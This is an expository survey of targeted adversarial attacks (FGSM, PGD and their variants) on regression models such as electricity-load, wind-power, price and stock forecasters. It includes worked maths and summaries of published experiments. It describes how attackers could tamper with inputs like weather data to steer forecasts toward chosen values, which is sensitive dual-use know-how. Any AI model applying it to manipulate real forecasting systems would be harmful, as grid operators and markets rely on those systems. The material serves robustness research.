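# Single-step and iterative adversarial attacks that push regression models toward a chosen output

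## What does it mean to attack a regression model toward a chosen output?

A regression model takes an input and returns one or more continuous numbers, such as the price of a house, a driver's reaction time, or the electricity a city will use tomorrow. An adversarial attack on such a model is a small, deliberate change to the input that alters the output. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a number in advance and tries to bring the prediction as close to it as possible, while other attackers only want the prediction to be wrong. Researchers developed the standard attack methods on image classifiers, which output labels, and several of the difficulties with attacking regression models come from reusing those methods on models that output numbers.

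Electricity load forecasting is a simple case. Grid operators use demand forecasts to decide which power stations to run. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, studied neural networks that predict load from past load, calendar information and temperature. The temperatures mostly come from outside weather services, so an attacker can change the forecast by tampering with the weather data, without touching the forecasting model. Changing the temperatures by a few degrees changed the predicted load by a large amount. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) describes how tampering with public weather data can also affect plans for restoring a local grid.

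We write x for the list of inputs and f(x) for the forecast. To choose a good change, the attacker needs to know how f responds to each input value. The input gradient gives this as a list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, one for each value. If the entry for the 3 p.m. temperature is 8 megawatts per degree, raising that temperature by half a degree raises the forecast by about 4 megawatts, as long as the model is roughly linear over that half degree. Backpropagation, which computes gradients with respect to a network's weights during training, can compute the input gradient just as efficiently.

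In practice, a white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, which a black-box attacker lacks. In Chen and colleagues' setting, a black-box attacker knows only the type of model, and must either train a substitute on similar data or estimate the model's gradients by querying it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and Auto-PGD are all white-box attacks, although an attacker can also run them on a substitute and hope that the result transfers to the target model.

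### The problem and its three quantities

Let δ be the change to the input and y' the output the attacker wants. The targeted problem is

minimise L(f(x + δ), y') over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input value i.

The loss function L measures how far the prediction is from y'. When the model predicts a single number, L is usually the squared error, (f(x + δ) − y')².

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any single input value. The target distance d = |y' − f(x)| is the gap between the chosen output and the prediction on the unchanged input. The target error |f(x + δ) − y'| is the gap that remains after the attack. If the load forecast is 900 megawatts and the attacker wants 950, then d is 50. An attack that raises the forecast to 940 leaves a target error of 10. An attack that overshoots to 1,020 leaves a target error of 70, which is larger than the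 original gap of 50.

A value of ε means little without its units. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, set ε = 0.15 on standardised wind speeds, which corresponds to about half a metre per second. The same value could be trivial or enormous on data scaled differently. Some studies also limit, for example, the number of values the attacker may alter or the average alteration. Requiring the altered data to be physically plausible can restrict the attacker further. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, attacked electricity-price forecasts and afterwards removed any solar generation that the attack had added at night, because a human user would notice it at once.

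The targeted problem doesn't involve the true outcome, which is a practical advantage because that outcome, such as tomorrow's load, is not yet known. An untargeted attacker, who wants to maximise the error against the truth, needs a substitute for it, usually the model's own prediction, as in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025). Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) pointed out in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* that this choice leaves a gradient method with no direction in which to start. For the squared error against a reference y, the gradient with respect to the input is 2(f(x) − y) times the input gradient of f, which is exactly zero when y = f(x). Balda and colleagues therefore start from a random nearby point, while Kortmann and Cramer add a little noise to the substitute. A targeted attack doesn't have this problem unless the prediction already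 equals the target or the model is locally flat.

### Why classification does not carry over directly

Success is easy to define for an attack on a classifier. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) counts as adversarial any allowed input for which the highest-scoring class is no longer the correct one. The attack has worked once the input crosses the boundary where the label flips. If the attacker wants the label "dog" and the score for "dog" ends up far above every other score, the attack has still succeeded, and the classifier is more confident in the label.

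Regression outputs have no class boundary for an attack to cross. Balda and colleagues write that there is "no natural margin in regression tasks". A change in output isn't enough to define success either. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, note that a regression model's output has to respond to a small change in input, whereas a good classifier should give the same answer. For example, a load forecast should change when the temperature rises by one degree. Some movement under attack is therefore normal, and researchers have to specify how far the output must move, and toward what, for an attack to count as successful.

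A classifier has a finite list of labels that an attacker can target, while a regression model has infinitely many possible outputs. *Adversarial Interaction Attack* (2021) gives this as the reason most earlier attacks on regression models were untargeted.

An attack with an exact numeric target can overshoot as well as fall short, and this is the difference from classification that matters most for comparing attack methods. If the model is close to linear, a longer step in the right direction moves a classifier's input deeper into the wanted class, but against a regression model it helps only until the prediction reaches y'. Every further unit the prediction moves adds a unit of target error. An attack on a regression model can therefore fail because it is too strong, which has no real counterpart in classification.

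### As wrong as possible, within limits, or exactly there

Attacks on regression models have different aims, and papers have called more than one of them "targeted". Heinrich and colleagues clear up most of this confusion by dividing attacks into three kinds: untargeted attacks, attacks that must satisfy a limit on the output, and attacks that aim for an exact value. The table splits the second kind in two because an output that overshoots still satisfies a threshold but can fall outside a range. In the table, y is the true outcome or a substitute for it, t is a minimum shift, and a and b are the ends of a range.

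| Goal | What the attacker asks for | Cost of overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| As wrong as possible | the largest (f(x + δ) − y)² | None: there is no target to pass |
| Past a threshold | f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) + t | None |
| Inside a range | a ≤ f(x + δ) ≤ b | None inside the range, rising beyond its far edge |
| At an exact value | the smallest (f(x + δ) − y')² | Rises as soon as the prediction passes y' |

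The threshold goal is the closest to classification, because the prediction has to cross a boundary. Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, attacked models that estimate drowsiness or reaction time from brain signals. Their loss, max{f(x) + t − f(x + δ), 0}, is positive while the prediction is below the threshold f(x) + t and zero beyond it, so overshooting the threshold isn't penalized.

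In their results, an iterated gradient-sign attack with a requested shift of 0.2 raised a neural network's mean drowsiness estimate from 0.237 to 0.497, a shift of 0.26, for drivers whose data the model had not seen in training. The attack succeeded on 99.97% of inputs by the threshold criterion. If the goal had been exactly f(x) + 0.2, it would have overshot by 0.06 on average, nearly a third of the requested shift. A second method in the same experiment also minimised the size of the input change. It raised the mean to 0.437, almost exactly on the threshold, because going further would generally take a larger input change. Two attacks with practically equal success rates can thus differ greatly in target error.

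*A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) uses another threshold, a minimum deviation from the original output in either direction. Chen and colleagues set a direction but no threshold. Their attacker tries to push the load forecast as high, or as low, as the budget permits, so a method that tends to overshoot has an advantage.

When the target is a range from a to b, Heinrich and colleagues maximise the forecast error minus a heavy penalty that applies only when the prediction falls outside the range. Because the objective still rewards error inside the range, the optimum tends to sit at the edge farther from the true value.

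One reason to pursue the harder, exact goal is to avoid detection. An untargeted attacker can't control how bad the forecast becomes, and an absurd forecast invites a check. Another reason is to influence decisions based on the forecast. Kortmann and Cramer fed manipulated price forecasts to a program that schedules energy-intensive industrial production, and found that the damage depended more on the direction of the manipulation than on its size. Chen, Dost and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Attacks on Time Series Forecasting*, likewise consider an attacker who seeks a specific outcome a substantially more severe threat, because such an attacker can manipulate the model to suit their own needs.

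### Where the target comes from

In experiments, researchers usually generate y' by a rule. The rule matters because it fixes the target distance for every input.

The simplest rule is a fixed shift, y' = f(x) + t. Every input then has the same target distance, |t|, which makes inputs easy to compare. Meng and colleagues used this rule with t = 0.2, but as a threshold.

Scaling ties the target to the size of the prediction. Govindarajulu, Amballa and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Attacks on Timeseries Forecasting*, set y' = f(x) + α|f(x)| with α equal to 1 or −1. For a positive prediction, this means doubling it or reducing it to zero. In both cases the distance d equals |f(x)|, so a large prediction gets a distant target and a prediction near zero gets a nearby one. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) instead attacks a model of Californian house values using twice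 the average value in the training data as the target, so every district gets the same y'. The distance is then large for cheap districts and may be zero for expensive ones.

A cap lowers predictions above a limit τ to τ and leaves the rest unchanged, so y' is the smaller of f(x) and τ. An attacker might use it to hide a peak in demand. Here d is f(x) − τ above the cap and zero below it, so for many inputs the best attack is to do nothing. Govindarajulu and colleagues also apply their shifts and caps to only a chosen time window, leaving the rest of the forecast unchanged.

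When the model predicts several hours at once, the target can be the shape of the whole forecast. Heinrich and colleagues used targets in which wind power rises, falls, stays constant or zigzags. An attacker is unlikely to want a zigzag, but it tests how freely an attack can change the forecast's shape. In *Forecasting Fails* (2025), the aim is to steer a weather model's prediction of an extreme event, such as a hurricane, toward an event chosen beforehand.

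Kortmann and Cramer set the target by mirroring the day's prices around their mean μ and tripling the deviations: y' = μ − 3(f(x) − μ). If the model predicts a price 20 euros above the mean for some hour, the target is 60 euros below the mean, so the distance d between prediction and target is 80 euros. In general, d is four times the gap between the hour's predicted price and the mean. The attack is meant to make a factory buy electricity when it is actually expensive.

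None of these rules guarantees that some input within the budget produces y'. A large target error may mean that the method failed to find such an input, or that no such input exists.

### Where the methods come from

All the methods started in image classification. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM, a single-step attack that follows from the paper's argument that neural networks behave almost linearly. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) repeated the step at a smaller size, calling this the basic iterative method, and added a version that aims at a chosen class. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treated the repeated step as projected gradient descent (PGD) and ran it from many random starting points. In 2020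 Croce and Hein published Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size. Regression studies adopted these methods with modest changes. Nguyen and Raff ran FGSM and a ten-step PGD in 2018 to make predictions as wrong as possible, and Govindarajulu and colleagues aimed FGSM, PGD and a modified Auto-PGD at chosen values in 2023. The names are not always used consistently. Heinrich and colleagues, for example, run what they call PGD without a random start, which makes it identical to the basic iterative method.

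## Where does a single gradient-sign step land?

The fast gradient sign method changes every input value once, by the full budget ε. To make a classifier output a chosen label, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, computed the loss for that label and stepped against its gradient. Govindarajulu and colleagues replaced the label with a number and used the same step on forecasting models:

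x' = x − ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y')).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the sign function turns each of its entries into +1, −1 or 0. The attacker computes one gradient, raises or lowers each input value by ε, and stops. The untargeted version has a plus instead of the minus. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* writes the targeted and untargeted goals as a single objective, multiplied by +1 or −1.

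The best step length depends on the attacker's goal, even though the formulas look alike. An attacker who wants the largest possible error from a linear model should always use the whole budget. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that for logistic regression, a linear classifier, the full step is exactly the most damaging change within the budget. With ε = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1, it raised a model's error rate from 1.6% to 99% on the task of distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s. If the goal is a particular output, the attacker should use the full step only when that output is far enough from the current prediction.

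### Only the side of the target matters

Take a model with one output and the squared error L = (f(x) − y')². The chain rule gives

∇L = 2(f(x) − y') · ∇f(x).

The gap f(x) − y' multiplies every entry of the gradient equally. A distant target therefore gives a large loss gradient and a nearby target a small one, but the sign function discards the size. All that remains of the target is whether it lies above or below the prediction. Write g for the input gradient ∇f(x), and let s be +1 if the target is above the prediction and −1 if it is below. The step becomes

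x' = x + ε · s · sign(g).

An attacker who wants to raise a load forecast by 1 megawatt will feed the model the same altered temperatures as one who wants to raise it by 100 megawatts. Replacing squared error with absolute error doesn't change this, because its gradient has the same signs.

*A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) derives a similar result for untargeted attacks on linear regression, showing that the true outcome affects the worst input change only through the sign of the prediction error. The sign is enough for an untargeted attacker, who needs only a direction, but a targeted attacker also needs to know where to stop, which the sign alone does not determine.

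Any gap at all between prediction and target, even one caused by rounding, triggers a full step.

### The one-step reach

When f is close to linear over the budget, a change δ shifts the prediction by about g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ. The gradient-sign step sets δᵢ = ε · s · sign(gᵢ). Since gᵢ · sign(gᵢ) = |gᵢ|, every input pushes the prediction the same way, and

f(x') ≈ f(x) + s · ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) = f(x) + s · S.

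The one-step reach is S = ε‖∇f(x)‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. S has the same units as the output. The sum leaves out any inputs the attacker can't alter. The formula is exact for a linear model and approximate for a nonlinear one.

S is also the most that any change within the budget can move a linear model's prediction, because each input can contribute at most ε|gᵢ|. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, use this limit to show that an untargeted attacker can raise an existing error e to exactly |e| + S. They also note that FGSM applies the same construction to a linearised neural network. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) gives the same identity for other ways of measuring the input change.

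In a targeted attack, the shift works against the gap instead of adding to it:

target error = |d − S|.

This gives three cases:

- If d > S, the step undershoots and leaves an error of d − S.
- If d = S, the prediction lands on the target.
- If d < S, the prediction overshoots by S − d. Once S is more than 2d, the overshoot is larger than the original gap, and the attacker would have done better to leave the input alone.

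Suppose a load forecast depends on 24 hourly temperatures, and changing one of them by a degree moves the forecast up or down by 2 megawatts on average. With a budget of half a degree per temperature, a full step moves the forecast by S = 0.5 × 24 × 2 = 24 megawatts. If the attacker wants to raise the forecast by 10 megawatts, a full step overshoots by 14.

The reach can be large even when each input matters little, because it grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that the output of a linear model shifts by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of their weights. Ribeiro and Schön give an example in which adding inputs makes a model both more accurate and easier to move. Each of n inputs carries a weak signal about the outcome, and the best predictor gives each one a weight of 1/√n. As n grows, the mean squared error falls as 1/n while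 the reach grows as ε√n. If the outcome has a standard deviation of 1 and ε = 0.1, the reach is 1 for 100 inputs and 10 for 10,000, so a full step on the larger model would overshoot almost any plausible target.

This example depends on the attacker's budget ε staying fixed. Each input shrinks as the number of inputs grows, so ε becomes very large relative to each one. If ε shrank in proportion to the inputs, S would stay constant. The attacker therefore has to compute S to predict an overshoot, because the number of inputs is not enough.

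### A worked example

Let the prediction be 2.00, the input gradient (0.5, −0.3, 0.2), and ε = 0.1. The absolute gradients sum to 1.0, so S = 0.1. To raise the prediction, the attacker adds 0.1 to the first and third inputs and subtracts 0.1 from the second. The changes to the first, second and third inputs raise the prediction by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The new prediction is 2.10 for every target above 2.00.

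| Target y' | Target distance d | Prediction after the step | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 0.30 | 2.10 | 0.20 |
| 2.10 | 0.10 | 2.10 | 0 |
| 2.06 | 0.06 | 2.10 | 0.04 |
| 2.02 | 0.02 | 2.10 | 0.08 |

The target at 2.02 was only 0.02 away at the start, so the attack quadrupled the error. An average over targets can hide this, since the mean gap across the four rows still falls from 0.12 to 0.08.

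Govindarajulu and colleagues saw behaviour that fits this pattern when they tried to cap a forecast of Google's stock price at 0.9 on a normalised scale. A forecast of 0.93 is 0.03 above the cap, so a step that lowers it by more than 0.06 would leave it further from the cap than before. With ε = 0.1, the iterative attacks flattened the forecast at the cap during the chosen window, while FGSM pulled it below the cap. They attribute this overshoot to FGSM being a single-step attack that "performs poorly for targets near the original input".

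FGSM can still be useful for targeted attacks. A full step reduces the error whenever d is more than half of S, and *Targeted Attacks on Time Series Forecasting* found both FGSM and its iterated form effective against forecasting models.

Step length matters for classifiers too, but less strictly. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) reports that a one-step attack on a digit classifier reaches a chosen digit only with the right amount of noise, which differs between digits, though any amount that lands inside the chosen class will do. When the attacker needs only a wrong label, the length may hardly matter. Kurakin and colleagues aimed a single step at the least likely class of each image, and a standard ImageNet classifier still gave the correct label for 30.8% of images when each pixel could change by up to 2 levels out of 255, and for 29.5% when the limit was 16. Researchers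 who worked on classifiers had little reason to adjust the step to the distance to the target.

### Shortening the step

The remedy in the linear, one-output case is to multiply the step by min(1, d/S):

x' = x + min(1, d/S) · ε · s · sign(g).

If the target is beyond reach, the factor is 1 and the attacker takes the ordinary FGSM step. If the target is within reach, the factor reduces the shift from S to d and the prediction lands on the target. In the worked example, the factor is 0.6 for the target at 2.06, so each input changes by 0.06. For the target at 2.02, the factor is 0.2 and each input changes by 0.02. Both errors fall to zero, while the error for the target at 2.30 stays at 0.20.

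After the shortened step, the target error is d − S when that is positive and zero otherwise. S is the largest shift the budget allows on a linear model, so no other attack within that budget can do better, even with more steps. The shortened step still uses only one gradient, so the fixed step length caused the overshoot.

*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) suggests that FGSM may be limited on complex models because its optimisation is too simple. That is a reasonable explanation when FGSM falls short of a distant target on a curved model. If it overshoots a nearby target, an attacker should try a shorter step before concluding that one gradient is not enough.

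The correction takes almost no extra computation because the attacker already has the loss gradient. For squared error, this is 2d times the input gradient of f, so dividing by 2d gives the gradient needed for S. On a curved model, d/S is only an estimate of the right length, but the attacker can try several lengths along the same direction and keep the one whose prediction is closest to the target. This requires extra predictions but no extra gradients. With several outputs, one scaling factor generally can't bring each output to its own target.

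### The same step from convex optimisation

Balda and colleagues give a general derivation of both step lengths. They linearly approximate a function L that the attacker wants to reduce to zero, then solve two optimisation problems. One minimises the approximation within a fixed budget for the input change, and the other finds the smallest input change that brings the approximation to zero.

Both solutions have closed forms and point in the same direction. When the budget limits each input value separately, the fixed-budget solution is −ε · sign(∇L), which is FGSM. The smallest-change solution replaces ε with L/‖∇L‖₁. Balda and colleagues wrote this for classifiers, where the fixed-budget attack stays small but may fail to change the label, and the smallest-change attack may alter the input noticeably.

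For a regression target, let L be the gap between the prediction and y'. L starts at d, and the entries of its gradient have the same absolute values as those of g, so the smallest sufficient budget is d/‖g‖₁. The shortened step is then the smallest-change solution if the attacker's budget is at least that large, and the FGSM step otherwise.

In this formula, L has to be the gap itself, not the squared error. The squared error starts at d², and the absolute values of its gradient's entries sum to 2d‖g‖₁, so the formula would give d/(2‖g‖₁), half the necessary change. On a linear model, the prediction would stop halfway to the target.

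The best direction depends on how the budget is measured. If the attacker may change the input by a total Euclidean length of ε, the best change is proportional to g, and the reach is ε times the Euclidean length of g. If the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack puts the whole change on the most influential input. As with the gradient-sign step, a full step can overshoot the target in both cases. For the gradient in the worked example and a budget of 0.1, the reach is 0.1 for the gradient-sign step, about 0.062 in the Euclidean case and 0.05 in the single-input case.

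### What Balda and colleagues found

The regression experiments were untargeted, meaning the goal was to push an image-producing network's output as far as possible from its normal output. The experiments compared two ways of simplifying this problem.

The linear attack approximates the squared error with a linear function, as FGSM does, and starts from a random nearby point because the gradient is zero at the original input. The quadratic attack linearises the network's outputs but still squares the error. It looks for the input change δ that maximises ‖Jδ‖², where the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input.

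With a Euclidean budget, the quadratic problem is solved exactly by the input direction that J stretches most. With a limit on the change to each input value, the problem is NP-hard when there are many outputs, so Balda and colleagues use a greedy approximation. They rank the inputs by influence, fix the sign of the change to the most influential one, and then give each remaining input the sign that best agrees with the combined effect so far. With a single output, J has one row and the solution is again the gradient-sign step, in either direction.

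These attacks were tested on two autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, and on a network that adds colour to grey images. The iterated linear attack took T steps of size ε/T, recomputing the gradient before each one, so its total budget equalled the single step's. Performance was measured by the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the output, averaged over 20 images. Iteration improved the linear attack on the autoencoder for handwritten digits. It helped much more on the colouring network, where it lowered the ratio by more than 10 decibels, or more than a tenfold increase in mean squared error. But on the digit autoencoder, the single-step quadratic attack was competitive even with the iterated attacks.

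These results show that using several gradients can work far better than using one, but they are weaker evidence about a targeted attack on a single output. With thousands of outputs, the first gradient depends heavily on the random starting point, and later steps can improve the direction even if the network is linear. This may account for part of the gain from iteration, and would help explain why the quadratic attack, which doesn't need a random start, did well with one step. In a targeted attack on one output, the gap between the initial prediction and the target already supplies a gradient, and a linear model has only one best direction toward the target.

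### The Jacobian-based attacker for tabular data

*An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems* (Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence closer to the one-output case. Its attack also aims to maximise error, but on networks that use tables of data to predict power plant output, red wine quality, the age of abalone (a shellfish) and flight arrival times.

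The attack linearises the network and computes the most effective input change in closed form, scaling the allowed change to how much each input normally varies. The linear approximation gives no reason to prefer this change to its opposite, so Gupta and colleagues run the real network on both and keep the one with the larger error. A targeted attacker would instead choose the sign according to whether the target is above or below the current prediction.

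They compared the attack with three kinds of random noise of the same overall size. The table gives the average shift in the prediction at Euclidean budgets of 0.1 and then 0.2 (0.05 and then 0.1 for abalone). The noise column gives the shift from the strongest of the three kinds at the smaller budget.

| Prediction task | Random noise | Attack, smaller budget | Attack, doubled budget |
|---|---|---|---|
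| Power plant output | 0.0014 | 0.0040 | 0.0080 |
| Red wine quality | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Abalone age | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Flight arrival time | 0.0027 | 0.0118 | 0.0240 |

The attack moved predictions about 2.4 to 12 times as far as the noise, whose effects on different inputs partly cancel. Doubling the budget almost exactly doubled the shift in three of the four tasks, as it would on a linear model. The wine model was the exception, and another result also suggests that it isn't linear. When Gupta and colleagues attacked only 8 of its 11 inputs, the average shift rose slightly, from 0.12 to 0.13. On a linear model, attacking fewer inputs with the same budget can never increase the shift.

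Gupta and colleagues also tried to improve the attack with projected gradient steps, starting from the closed-form solution and searching for a good step size each time, but report that this "only brings a marginal improvement". Near-linear behaviour would explain this, because one gradient already gives almost the largest shift available. The finding applies to small, fully connected networks and to attackers who want as much error as possible, so it doesn't show how many steps a larger or more curved model needs, or whether a full step stops at a nearby target.

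The abalone results show how badly a full step could mislead someone testing a defence. Gupta and colleagues retrained the networks with spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify a change. At the larger budget, the average shift for abalone fell from 0.72 to 0.23. Suppose an attacker wants to move the prediction by 0.2 on an input with the average shift. The full step would miss by 0.52 on the original network and by only 0.03 on the retrained one. Judged by target error, the defence would seem to have made the network easier to attack, although the attacker could now move the prediction only a third as far. With the shortened step, the attacker could hit the target on both networks if they were linear over that range.

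## What do repeated projected steps add, and how many are enough?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and computes a new gradient before each one. If a step carries the prediction past the target, the loss gradient changes sign and the next step moves the prediction back, so PGD can correct an overshoot that FGSM leaves in place. When the model is nonlinear, the new gradients also correct the direction of the steps.

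### The procedure

The attacker starts from the original input, x₀ = x, or from a random point within the budget, and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ − α · sign(∇L(f(xₖ), y'))).

In each round, the attacker computes the loss gradient at the current input xₖ, changes every input value by the step size α in the direction that lowers the loss, and applies the projection Π. When the limit applies to each input value separately, the projection clips any value that has moved more than ε from its original back to a distance of exactly ε. Because ε is always measured from the original input, a thousand steps can't change any value by more than one FGSM step does.

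More PGD steps search the same region more thoroughly without making it larger. No number of steps can bring the prediction closer to y' than the best input in that region does. On a linear model with one output, a single step of the right length already finds an input that good, so PGD can at best match that single step.

This example again uses the model with a prediction of 2.00, an input gradient of (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and ε = 0.1. The absolute gradients sum to 1.0, so a step of size α moves the prediction by exactly α. The table shows six steps of PGD with squared error.

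| Target y' | Step size α | Prediction after steps 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 0.025 | 2.025, 2.05, 2.075, 2.10, 2.10, 2.10 |
| 2.06 | 0.025 | 2.025, 2.05, 2.075, 2.05, 2.075, 2.05 |
| 2.02 | 0.025 | 2.025, 2.00, 2.025, 2.00, 2.025, 2.00 |
| 2.06 | 0.01 | 2.01, 2.02, 2.03, 2.04, 2.05, 2.06 |

For the target at 2.30, four steps use up the budget and the projection cancels every later step, so PGD ends at 2.10, just as FGSM did. For the target at 2.06, with steps of 0.025, the prediction ends up alternating between 2.05 and 2.075 indefinitely. The error is then either 0.01 or 0.015, compared with 0.04 for FGSM.

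When the target is 2.02, the prediction alternates between 2.025 and the original 2.00. An attacker who stops after an even number of steps therefore gains nothing, even though the previous step missed the target by only 0.005.

With α = 0.01, three steps move the prediction to 2.03 and six move it to exactly 2.06. On a computer, rounding usually leaves a tiny gap after the sixth step, and a seventh would move the prediction 0.01 away from 2.06.

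### Keeping the best point

The simplest remedy is to record the input with the smallest target error so far and return it at the end. This requires only one extra prediction, for the final point, because PGD already computes the prediction at every step. If the original input is also a candidate, the attack can never return an input with a larger target error than the original.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of oscillation on image classifiers in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. With a fixed step size, each point depends only on the one before it, so once PGD returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same sequence forever and further steps are useless. Stopping then gave exactly the same results as a full run of up to 1,000 steps per image, with up to 96% fewer steps.

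In the experiments by Doldo and colleagues, the cycles lay on the boundary of the allowed region, where the projection kept pushing the attack back. The researchers note that a fixed step could also circle an optimum inside the region, but they never saw this happen. Such interior cycles should be common in targeted regression, because any target closer than the one-step reach S of a near-linear model is attainable without the full budget, and PGD will circle it unless a step lands exactly on it. An attacker who detects such a cycle can shorten the step and continue. Auto-PGD shortens its steps by its own rule.

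Doldo and colleagues also found that the PGD code in three popular attack libraries runs every step without checking for success along the way. This mostly wastes time with a classifier, but with a regression model, an attack that returns only its last point can lose some or all of its earlier gains.

### Matching the step size to the number of steps

The number of steps T and the step size α have to satisfy two conditions:

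- T · α must be at least ε. Otherwise an attack that starts at the original input can't move any value to the edge of its budget, and it has less reach than FGSM.
- α‖∇f‖₁, the shift from one step, must be small enough for the precision the attacker wants. Near a target within reach, the last point on a linear model can miss by almost this much, and the best point by up to half of it.

For a fixed T, these conditions conflict. The smallest step that can still use the full budget is α = ε/T, and each such step moves a linear model's prediction by S/T. In the earlier load example, S is 24 megawatts and the attacker wants to raise the forecast by 10. Ten steps of ε/10 move the forecast by 2.4 megawatts each, so it eventually alternates between 9.6 and 12 megawatts above its original value. At best, it misses the target by 0.4 megawatts.

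To guarantee that the best point misses any reachable target by at most τ, the attacker needs α ≤ 2τ/‖∇f‖₁ and therefore T ≥ S/(2τ). A precision of 0.1 megawatts would take 120 steps in this example. The attacker needs this many only because α is fixed, since one shortened step would be enough for a linear model.

A random start makes the condition on distance stricter. Suppose the best attack raises one input by ε, but the random start puts that input 0.6ε below its original value. The input must then move 1.6ε. If T · α is only ε, it ends up 0.4ε above its original value. To reach any point in the region from any start, the attacker needs T · α ≥ 2ε.

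This probably explains a strange result in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, which tested untargeted attacks on four forecasting models. The iterative attacks used ten steps of ε/10. The table gives the average increase in mean squared error.

| Data | FGSM | Ten steps from the original input | Ten steps from a random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 6.1% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
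| Electricity consumption | 8.0% | 7.5% | 5.4% |
| Road traffic | 3.1% | 3.1% | 1.9% |

The paper introduces PGD with a random start as the stronger method, yet it did worst on all three datasets. On a linear model, if the starts are uniformly random and the steps add up to ε, inputs end up on average with three quarters of the best possible change. The random-start attack achieved between 61% and 75% of FGSM's effect, roughly in line with this calculation. The match can't be exact because the experiment also forced overlapping forecasts to share the same altered data, which weakened the attacks in other ways.

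*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found a similar effect when it varied only the step size (α) of a ten-step attack on cybersecurity classifiers. PGD was weaker than FGSM at α = 0.01, grew steadily stronger as α increased, and overtook FGSM once α reached 0.05. Ten steps of 0.01 cover only 0.1, a third of the distance covered by a single step of 0.30, although the paper states that they add up to a budget of 0.30.

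Other regression studies choose steps that add up to more than ε. Kortmann and Cramer set α = 4ε/(3T), for a total distance of 1.33ε. Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, used α = 1.5ε/T to attack stock forecasts, for a total of 1.5ε. Both attacks start at the original input, so they can use the full budget and still have some distance left for inputs that have to change direction.

### What new gradients are worth

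An input may have to change direction because its effect depends on the others. Suppose a model with two inputs has the prediction

f(x + δ) = 2.00 + 0.5δ₁ + 0.1δ₂ − 4δ₁δ₂,

and the attacker wants 2.08 with ε = 0.1. At the original input both gradients are positive, so FGSM raises both inputs by 0.1 and gets 2.02. Shortening the step hardly helps, since no step in that direction gets above 2.0225.

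PGD with α = 0.05 also raises both inputs at first. But once the first input has risen by 0.05, raising the second lowers the prediction. PGD therefore starts lowering the second input, and the prediction goes from 2.02 to 2.05, 2.065 and finally 2.08, the highest value the budget allows. Two steps satisfy T · α ≥ ε but reach only 2.05. The condition is necessary for using the full budget, but it doesn't guarantee the best result.

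The benefit of extra steps depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues found that they brought almost no improvement on small networks for tabular data. Luszczynski found a large improvement on N-HiTS, a deep forecasting network trained on ten years of prices for 360 stocks. The network predicts 20 days from the previous 100, using rolling averages, volatility and other quantities calculated from the price. With changes of up to 2% of a stock's median price, one untargeted step raised the mean absolute error from 2.15 to 2.57, while the iterative version raised it to 3.38. The iterative version therefore added almost three times as much error as the single step.

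Few regression studies vary the number of steps while holding the rest constant. Campagne (2020), in *Adversarial training applied to Convolutional Neural Network for photometric redshift predictions*, comes close. The network estimates a galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance, from images in five colour bands. It does so by assigning probabilities to 180 narrow ranges, so the attack used a classification loss, and its aim was to make the estimate wrong. With ε = 0.01, the results were:

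| Attack | Spread of the errors | Share of large errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.011 | 1% |
| One step | 0.066 | 42% |
| Ten steps of ε/10 | 0.082 | 59% |

One step produced more than three quarters of the increase in spread that ten steps achieved. Going from ten steps to twenty raised both measures by about 10% more. If the step size stayed at ε/10, this also doubled the distance the attack could travel, so the extra gradients may not explain the whole gain. Random starts made very little difference.

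Classifiers show the same diminishing returns. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the accuracy of a network trained to resist attacks during a seven-step attack. Accuracy was 65.5% after one step, 46.7% after three and 43.2% after seven. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the loss levelled off before the twentieth step at both budgets tested. Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps or fewer for the images on which their attack succeeded, although a few images took far more.

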